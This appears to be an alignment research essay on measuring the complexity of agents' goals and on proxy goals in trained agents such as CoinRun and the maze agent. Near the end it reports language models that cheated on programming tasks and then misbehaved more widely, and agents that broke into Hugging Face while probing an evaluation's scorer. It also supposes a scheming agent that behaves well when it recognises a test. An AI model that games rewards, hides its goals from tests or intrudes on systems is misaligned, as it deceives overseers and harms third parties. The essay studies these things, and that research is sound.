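The simplest way to measure a policy's complexity is to record what the agent does and compress the record. If a predictive model gives an action a probability of p, an efficient code stores that action in −log₂ p bits, so predictable behaviour takes fewer bits. If there are four possible moves and the model gives each the same probability, each move takes 2 bits.

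In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) predict the moves of a triangle on a grid by counting how often each move followed each situation, defined as the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. In a new situation, every move has a probability of 1/4. After one left turn in that situation, another has a probability of 2/5, and after two, 3/6. Three left turns in the same situation therefore take about 4.3 bits to record, instead of the 6 needed without prediction. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves took 26 bits instead of 50. When it moved randomly for 100 steps, they took 204 bits instead of 200.

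A record of an agent's behavior covers only the situations the agent met. If a greenhouse contains no cacti, which can be dry without drooping, a robot that waters dry plants and one that waters drooping plants leave identical records. Researchers can put the agent in new situations, but its measured complexity then depends on which ones they choose.

### Prequential coding

Like the tally, prequential coding learns to predict the data while compressing it, but it can use any learner, including a neural network. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the method to work by Dawid and Rissanen in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to deep networks.

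Suppose Alice has a set of labelled images and Bob has the same images without labels. Both start with the same untrained network and the same random seed. Alice sends Bob the first few labels, and both train their networks on them. Their networks are still identical, so Alice can use hers to compress the next few labels and Bob can use his to decode them. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and can train the final network without Alice sending him any parameters.

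If p_i is the network after it has learned from i examples, the total cost of N labels is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i)

Some of this cost remains even for the final network, p_N, because it still can't predict every label with certainty. Subtracting that part leaves an estimate of the network's own complexity:

complexity of p_N ≈ L_preq − Σ −log₂ p_N(y_i | x_i)

Marty and colleagues counted the bits in a model by measuring the area between its learning curve and the curve's final level. A network that learns quickly has low complexity by this measure.

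One could apply the method to an agent by treating its observations as the images and its actions as the labels, then training a second network, the student, to predict the actions. The following figures are invented.

| Actions | Student's cost per action | Final student's cost per action | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 2.0 bits | 0.1 bits | 190 bits |
| Next 400 | 1.0 bits | 0.1 bits | 360 bits |
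| Next 1,500 | 0.3 bits | 0.1 bits | 300 bits |
| Next 8,000 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits | 0 bits |

Sending all 10,000 actions costs 1,850 bits. The final student would need 1,000, so the policy's estimated complexity is 850 bits.

Blier and Ollivier's results show how much the choice of code matters. The 60,000 labels in MNIST take about 199,000 bits without prediction. Sending a trained network's parameters as 32-bit numbers took more than 8.6 million bits, which would suggest that the network had compressed nothing. With prequential coding, the labels and the network together took 4,100 bits, and the network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

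The theory behind the subtraction is incomplete. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) justifies it with the rule that, up to a constant, the Kolmogorov complexity of a model equals that of the model and data together minus that of the data given the model. But the paper calls the resulting estimate crude and not rigorous. One difficulty is that practical codes give only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound on anything. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra code length from coding data while still learning is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters, relative to the distribution of parameters that the same training algorithm produces.

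The estimate therefore depends on the learner. For example, a policy based on the parity of many bits would get a far higher complexity estimate with a transformer student than with an LSTM student. Blier and Ollivier also got different totals from the same network design when they changed the training procedure. Large networks can overfit their first few examples, which adds to the total even if the final function is simple. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new CIFAR-10 labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early mistakes.

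Giving the student the same architecture as the agent makes the choice of student less arbitrary. The result then roughly measures how easily such networks learn the policy from labels, so it would not be very surprising to find that agents tend to learn "simple" policies. They might not even tend to do so, since networks trained to copy an agent can divide their inputs differently from the agent itself.

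### Compressing the weights

Instead of training a student, researchers can compress the agent's own parameters and see how much compression it tolerates. There are several ways to do this:

- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.
- Quantising rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values. With 16 values, each weight takes 4 bits.
- Low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with the product of two narrow ones. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million entries, but two tables of 1,000 by 10 have only 20,000 between them.

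Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, define a network's compressibility as the most compression it can take before its loss rises by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. Their theory connects this to the share of parameter space that works almost as well. They give a model a code of length

log₂ (total volume / volume of settings within ε of the model)

A model that occupies a larger volume gets a shorter code, much as a function with a larger P(f) counts as simpler when the untrained network serves as the reference machine. For a small tolerance ε, the code length is roughly λ × log₂(1/ε), where λ is the local learning coefficient that Elliott and colleagues estimated for their gridworld agents. If this relation held for those agents at ε = 0.001, an agent that heads for the corner (λ = 126) would take about 1,260 bits to encode, and one that goes straight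 to the cheese (λ = 329) would take about 3,280.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. For each copy, they found the smallest number of distinct values to which the weights could be limited while keeping the loss within the tolerance. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ, and the linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation. (The formula predicts that the number's logarithm rises linearly, which could look similar over a narrow range.) They caution that estimates of λ are sensitive to the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

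The tolerance of 0.5 is generous. If the loss is in the usual units, the compressed model can give the correct token about 40% less probability on average. A language model could lose a rarely used goal entirely and stay within that limit. Even with a strict tolerance, the loss is measured on a particular dataset, so compression could replace "reach the coin" with "reach the right-hand edge" without increasing the loss on the training levels.

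Weight compression can also give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Because a ReLU unit leaves positive sums unchanged, multiplying everything that feeds into it by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights are both 0.5, and quantisation rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so neither weight changes. After the rescaling they are 5 and 0.05, so the outgoing weight rounds to zero and disconnects the unit. Pruning the smallest weights would also disconnect it. In theory λ stays the same, because rescaling multiplies nearby volumes by a constant. Comparing two networks by pruning or quantising, however, requires first putting their weights on a common scale.

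For a fine-tuned model, one can compress the change in its parameters instead. The usual test is to train the model along only a few random directions in parameter space. The smallest number of directions that still gives good performance is called the intrinsic dimension. Urdshals and colleagues cite a case where 200 directions were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of its full performance. At 32 bits each, those 200 numbers take 6,400 bits. This measure is closer than the others to what Carlsmith had in mind, because it counts only what fine-tuning adds to a model that already has its concepts. But it includes everything fine-tuning adds, such as new skills and habits.

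None of these tools separates a goal from the rest of the policy. A 2% error in a 5,000-bit measurement of the whole policy is 100 bits, twice Carlsmith's upper limit for a pointer.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of predicting the same behaviour. One treats the system as a "device", a rule from inputs to outputs, like the tally of the triangle's moves. The other treats it as an "agent", which has a goal and a planner that usually picks the best action for that goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

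If y is the record of moves, the two predictions are

M_device(y) = Σ w_d × P(y | device d)

M_agent(y) = Σ w_u × P(y | goal u)

where the weights w are prior probabilities. In principle, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | y) = M_agent(y) / (M_agent(y) + M_device(y))

In the experiments, the triangle could be heading for any of four coloured balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. The planner's error rate is unknown, and every rate is equally likely beforehand. If the triangle takes the single best move 20 times in a row, the probability of those moves given the right goal is 1/21. Multiplying by 1/4 for the choice of goal gives 1/84, or 6.4 bits, compared with 40 bits for 20 unpredicted moves.

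The table converts some of their results to bits.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | **26** | 54 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | **16** |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | **104** |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 93 | **44** |
| Moves at random | **204** | 208 |

The method classifies the path in the fourth row as an agent's only if the planner can switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation takes 133 bits, more than the device explanation. The classification therefore depends on which agents the researchers included. The experimenters also chose the triangle's paths, so the results show that the method separates clear cases, but they don't show what it would find in a trained network.

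The comparison doesn't count the planner or the map of the grid towards the complexity of the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues recognise that this can make almost anything look like an agent, and for one version of the method they suggest counting the length of each goal twice to compensate. They also point out that the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, plays well without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is still a much shorter description of that network than a list of its weights. A high probability of being an agent therefore means that a simple goal predicts the behaviour well, whether or not the network plans.

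### How well a goal predicts a policy

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but give a score instead of a verdict. For a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, they consider agents that choose action a in state s with probability

π_κ(a | s) ∝ exp(κ × Q(s, a))

Here Q is roughly the value the agent can expect after taking the action, and κ measures how reliably it picks better actions. It acts at random if κ is 0 and perfectly as κ approaches infinity. The score is

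MEG_U(π) = max over κ of E_π [ Σ ( log π_κ(a | s) − log(1 / number of actions) ) ]

where E_π is the average over the behaviour of the agent under study. MEG, short for maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than guessing does.

Suppose a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best κ is ln 2, which predicts exactly these percentages. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so would a mouse that always avoided it, because κ can be negative. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving κ cancels it out.

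When researchers don't know the goal, they can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network in a windy gridworld, where the agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The actual reward's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the fitted utility function's score stayed between 32 and 36. With a larger area, the agent went only to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better. For the one-square goal, the fitted function scored slightly lower than the actual reward, probably because the search missed the best function.

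The score also depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. A policy that acted randomly 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the actual reward but 26.1 for the fitted function. One likely reason is that the formula assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas random actions can easily take the agent off the cliff. The fitted function can then compensate for the inaccurate model of the agent's errors.

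MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent's MEG score is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the scheming greenhouse robot's watering affects next year only through this year's reward, the robot will score at least as high for pursuing the reward as for pursuing control of more greenhouses, so MEG can't show that the reward is only a means.

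The choice of outcomes can also determine the score. If U can assign values to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because U can reward whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out. They also mention penalising complex utility functions as another solution.

### A proposed test on a maze agent

The following proposed protocol would estimate a goal's complexity by combining that penalty with the comparison between agents and devices.

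1. Train agents in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. Record their moves in new mazes of the same kind.
2. Before looking at the moves, choose a small language for reward functions, with terms such as "cheese", "corner" and "distance", and a planner like the one in the MEG formula.
3. For each length in bits, find the reward function up to that length that best predicts the recorded moves. There are only about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer, so a computer could try all of them in small mazes.
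4. Plot the prediction error against the length, and note where longer reward functions stop helping.
5. Move the cheese, record the agents again, and test the same reward functions on the new moves, refitting only κ.

The results for one agent might look like this, with invented costs in bits per move.

| Reward function | Length | Cheese in the corner | Cheese moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 2.00 | 2.00 |
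| "Top right corner" | 12 bits | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| "Cheese" | 20 bits | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| "Top right corner, with few left turns" | 45 bits | 0.29 | 0.33 |

In the original mazes, corner and cheese predict equally well, and the corner is favoured only because its description is 8 bits shorter. Moving the cheese shows which of the two predicts the agent's moves better. The 45-bit function predicts slightly better still, but over 1,000 moves in the new mazes it saves only 20 bits, less than the 33 it adds to the description.

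The same analysis should include rules without goals. Suppose a 60-bit rule predicts the moves in the original mazes at 0.9 bits each. Encoding the rule and 500 moves takes 510 bits, compared with 162 for the corner goal. But if the planner takes 600 bits and is counted, the total for the goal rises to 762, more than the rule's 510. Researchers should report the totals with and without the planner.

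Researchers would need many agents and many pairs of goals to test the simplicity prediction. If the prediction is right, agents should pursue the goal with the shorter description more often when the cheese moves, and the margin should grow with the difference in length. The lengths shouldn't depend on one invented language, so the researchers could also use prequential coding to measure how quickly a network with the agents' architecture learns to recognise cheese or a corner. They should first run the whole procedure on artificial agents with known goals to check that it recovers those goals.

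### What behaviour leaves open

Even a clear result would depend on the planner in step 2. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that very different pairs of planner and reward can produce the same policy and have almost the same description length, so the protocol gives a definite answer only because the planner is fixed in advance. If the real agent tends to avoid left turns because of a flaw in its planning, the fitted reward will represent the flaw as a preference. Moving the cheese also distinguishes only between goals the researchers thought of, and a schemer that recognised the test could behave as if it had the intended goal.

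Evidence from inside the network could help with the choice of planner. If researchers found where the network represents the cheese's position, they could alter that representation without changing the image. An agent that walked to the false position would be using its concept of cheese to choose its route. Researchers could also look for values that track possible future positions, which an agent following a fixed rule would not need. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input. They expect that knowing the network's algorithm could reveal a goal that still applies in unfamiliar situations, but in 2024 they considered methods that examine the network's internals too immature to replace behavioural ones.

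With access to the weights, researchers could also compare two goals more directly. They could start from one network that already solves mazes and recognises both cheese and corners, and fine-tune one copy to seek each. They could then measure the smallest change to the weights that produces each goal, by its intrinsic dimension or by the number of bits needed to store it. Because both copies start with the same skills and concepts, most of the planner's complexity would cancel out. The comparison would show which goal required the smaller change to that particular network, but an agent that learned its concepts and its goal together might still acquire the other goal.

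## Do the proxy goals found in trained agents match the predictions?

Researchers have trained several agents that pursued unintended goals, but they did not measure the complexity of those goals in bits. Many of the goals look simple. For example, "run to the right" sounds simpler than "fetch the coin", and the agent trained to fetch a coin did run to the right. But once an agent is known to have a goal, it is easy to find a sense in which that goal is simple.

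### Predicting the goal beforehand

To test a simplicity prediction, researchers have to rank the candidate goals by a stated measure of simplicity before they see what the agent does. Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposed a suitable test. Researchers would train an agent where several obvious goals explain the reward equally well, see which goal it pursues when they conflict, and check whether changing the network's inductive biases changes that goal.

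The maze experiment shows why the ranking has to come first. In 2019, Hubinger sketched a version in which a green arrow marks the end of each maze until someone moves it. The intended goal was to reach the end, and the proxy was to reach the arrow. He expected agents to favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to specify in terms of their inputs. Langosco and colleagues reversed the roles in their maze, making an object (a piece of cheese) the intended goal and a place the proxy. Their agent went to the place, but one that went to the cheese would have fitted Hubinger's sketch just as well.

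Langosco and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn a proxy because its features are simpler, because the network's biases favour those features, or because the proxy gives the agent more frequent feedback. If any of these reasons can explain a result, it is hard to think of a proxy that would count against the prediction.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Suppose researchers build 20 environments, each with a proxy that looks simpler than the intended goal, and the agents choose between the two at random. About ten will pursue the proxy. If the researchers publish only those ten, every published case will match the simplicity prediction even though simplicity had no effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. They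 also say that their framework doesn't predict which goal training will produce.

### Coins and walls

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun, with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still collected it slightly more often than an agent that could not see coins and collected them only by accident.

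*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent overperformed by 3.63%. This small advantage may not mean that the coin attracted the agent. The paper describes it as plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

For an agent that sees only pixels, the right-hand end takes a shorter program to specify as a goal than the coin does. It is also the less sensitive goal, because the agent's route doesn't change when the coin moves. But "the right-hand end" could mean "keep moving right" or "reach the wall". To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made it possible to walk through the wall, and the agent did so all 114 times it got there.

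The critic, which predicts future reward, instead gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic shared a large part of their network and learned from the same levels, so a single ranking of goals by simplicity can't correctly predict what both learned. Their different jobs may explain the difference. The actor can do well by nearly always choosing "right", whereas the critic needs a visible sign that the reward is close. This explanation depends on what each part has to compute, not on how long a goal's description is.

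"Keep moving right" may not be a goal of the CoinRun agent, because "a device that runs right and jumps over obstacles" would probably describe the agent quite well. Under the formal definition used by Langosco and colleagues, a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the test by Orseau and colleagues classifies the system as an agent rather than a device. They checked this definition on gridworld paths they had generated to imitate different kinds of failure. They did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

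### Colour before shape

The best match between a measured ranking and a learned preference comes from image classifiers. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of symbols in which several cues predicted the label equally well. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium-sized green triangles, and class 3 only large blue ellipses. A network trained on these pictures will label a small blue triangle as class 1 if it relies on size, class 2 if it relies on shape, and class 3 if it relies on colour.

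All three network designs tested relied overwhelmingly on colour, and this preference was stable across ten random starting points. One design also picked up a little of the other cues, in the order scale, shape, orientation. With colour removed from the comparison, scale became the dominant cue.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest network of one design that could learn to label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error.

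| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This ranking matches the order of the networks' preferences. Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. But Scimeca and colleagues used the ranking to explain preferences they had already observed. They call it an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, although it is closer to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity.

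They also measured how much they had to disturb the parameters of a network that relied on one cue before retraining made it switch to another. By this measure, colour had the largest region of parameter space, followed by shape, scale and orientation. This makes shape simpler than scale, the reverse of their order by parameter count, and here parameter count better predicted which cue the networks preferred. In a separate test, face classifiers preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but they estimated complexity only for the symbols.

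Their ranking can be tested on an experiment that was not used to produce it. In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour took far fewer parameters than shape in the symbol pictures, so the agent should prefer the gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

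Neither paper made this prediction, and a random guess between two options would be right half the time. Colour may also be simple here mainly because of how a computer stores an image. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Yellow and pure red both have high red values, but only yellow has a high green value, so an agent could use that value to find the yellow object.

### Keys, shields and questions

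In another game by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had two chests for every key, and test levels had the reverse. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The keys-and-chests game is the clearest case of a prediction made in advance. The 2019 proposal for the game said that the agent might learn the "simple" goal of collecting keys. It didn't specify a measure of simplicity, though, and the phrases "collect keys" and "open chests" are about equally long. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it comes across keys more often than it earns reward.

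The game displays the keys an agent holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This detail does favour simplicity, because a goal like "go to anything that looks like a key" would produce this behaviour and is shorter than a goal that makes an exception for the display.

Agents only partly adopted the simplest proxy goal in a gridworld from Shah and colleagues. An agent there gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, and a shield protects it once. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they could have learned to prefer shields always or only when monsters were present. The first preference is shorter to describe because it has no condition. In 200-step episodes, after the monsters had gone, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples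 than agents that had trained on long episodes, but their preference for shields was only partial. A partial preference takes longer to describe than either of the other two.

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which the computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Perhaps the simplest rule that fits all ten is "ask two questions, then answer", but Gopher didn't follow it. It asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three. With no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

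The unintended goal is described as asking the user at least one question. Written as a program, the intended rule is "while anything is unknown, ask; then answer", and the unintended one is "ask; repeat while anything is unknown; then answer". The two are about the same length, but the unintended rule is less sensitive to the input because its first reply is always a question. The result can also be explained without comparing length or sensitivity, since every answer in the examples came after a question.

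In a 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included its past reward.

It is hard to say which goal is simpler here. "Get reward" might need the shorter pointer, because the agent receives the reward directly as a single number but has to recognise its partner, which is a moving body. But an extra training task had taught the agent to predict the partner's position, so it already had that concept. The behaviour each goal requires more clearly favours the proxy, since an agent that pursued its partner would only have to follow it, while an agent that pursued reward would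 have to notice the penalties, stop following and explore.

### A network that wants cheese in some mazes

The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues seems at first to have a simple goal, reaching the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a version trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the 5×5 region in that corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner.

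The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. Over 1,000 mazes, that is about 110 more correct predictions than always guessing "cheese", but still 176 errors.

The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's behavior even after controlling for the number of steps. This is odd for an agent that plans. If the agent assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and cared less about whatever took longer to reach, only the number of steps should matter. Cheese just behind a wall would count as far away if the path around the wall were long. The network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

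The network learned something like "go to the corner, unless the cheese looks close", even though "go to the cheese" takes fewer words and would have earned full reward in training. In the training levels, heading for the top right always brought the agent near the cheese, so it needed the cheese's position only for the last few steps. Two crude rules may have been easier to learn than one general ability to locate cheese anywhere and plan a route to it.

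To guard against hindsight bias, members of the team recorded individual predictions throughout the project and invited readers to do the same, according to *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One researcher predicted that the agent would go to the top right unless it was near the cheese, reasoning that this was the simplest algorithm. The prediction was roughly right about the effect of distance, but the researcher had already discussed some of the results with the team and didn't say how to measure an algorithm's simplicity.

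Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, and their results are the best evidence that any of these agents has something like a goal. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of internal values, and in 11 of them high values mark where the cheese is. When they changed a single value out of 32,768, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that value. So the agent uses an internal representation of the cheese to choose its route, at least some of the time.

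Moving the real cheese affected the agent more than editing all 11 grids did, so other parts of the network probably also track the cheese's position, which a short program would store only once.

### How much data removes a proxy

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomisation helped further. If each of those levels, which would number 2,000 out of 100,000, penalised the proxy by even one bit, the intended goal could be 2,000 bits longer and still be favoured under the accounting of Marty and colleagues. The result therefore shows that data can overcome the preference for the right-hand end, but it doesn't show whether the preference amounted to five bits or a thousand.

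The maze proxy was harder to remove. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even before then, many training mazes had the cheese outside the exact corner, but these were only weak evidence against the proxy because an agent that reaches the corner is still close to the cheese.

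*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this more precise. Scale the rewards so that the best possible total is at most 1. Let α be the share of training levels where pursuing the proxy can cost reward, and let ε be how far below the best average reward a trained policy may fall. If

α ≤ ε

then at least one policy that pursues the proxy performs well enough for training to accept it. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best policy may leave it as it is.

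The paper proposes using a second program to choose training levels instead of choosing them at random. The program looks for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, is largest. For an agent that ignores the cheese, these are mazes where the cheese is not in its usual place. The agent then trains mostly on these mazes, so its average loss can rise from 0.01 to as much as 1. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible will also come within ε of the best reward after deployment, whatever mixture of the same levels it meets. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were better than random levels at preventing agents from learning the proxy goal, though not in every case.

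This method works only if developers can generate the revealing levels and reward the agent correctly on them. *CoinRun* tries to remove the need for reward on those levels. Its agent first trained with the coin on the right, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly.

The condition on α and ε shows only that a proxy can survive. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly leaves out the network's biases, so it doesn't show whether a simple proxy is more likely to survive than a complicated one.

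### Agents that exploit their scoring

Unintended behaviour in more capable agents is harder to compare with a simplicity prediction. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved more widely. Cheating earned reward, which is enough to explain why the models learned it. Simplicity might help explain why the misbehaviour spread, as it might for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning.

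METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Nobody has measured the complexity of the goals in either case, and these systems may not have stable goals. "Get a high score" and "do the task" are both short phrases, so the length of the description doesn't show which goal is simpler.

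### The cases side by side

The table compares the candidate goals by program length and by sensitivity to the input. Apart from the parameter counts for the symbols, the comparisons are rough judgements made with the results already known. Sensitivity fits more of the cases than program length does, but a measure chosen after seeing the results is likely to fit them well.

| Case | Candidate goals | Shorter program | Less sensitive | What the system did | Ranked in advance? |
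|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin, or right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Ran right, even through the wall | No |
| Maze, cheese always in the corner | Cheese, or corner | Corner | Corner | Went to the corner | No |
| Maze, cheese near the corner | Cheese, or corner | Corner, but it doesn't fully fit the training levels | Corner | Usually chose the cheese, depending on distance | Forecasts, but no named measure |
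| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow things, or diagonal lines | Yellow things | Yellow things | Chose yellow 89% of the time | No |
| Keys and chests | Keys, or chests | About equal | Keys | Collected all the keys first | Yes, but no named measure |
| Monsters and shields | Shields always, or only with monsters present | Always | Always | Something in between | No |
| Gopher's questions | Ask at least once, or only about unknowns | About equal | Ask at least once | Asked at least once | No |
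| Spheres and a partner | Follow the partner, or get reward | Unclear | Follow the partner | Followed the partner | No |
| Classifiers of symbols | Colour, scale, shape or orientation | Colour (by parameter count) | Not measured | Relied mainly on colour | No |
| Language models that cheated | Do the task, or get a high score | Not measured | Not measured | Cheated, then misbehaved more widely | No |
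| Agents in the security evaluation | Do the task, or understand the scorer | Not measured | Not measured | Seemed to investigate the scorer | No |
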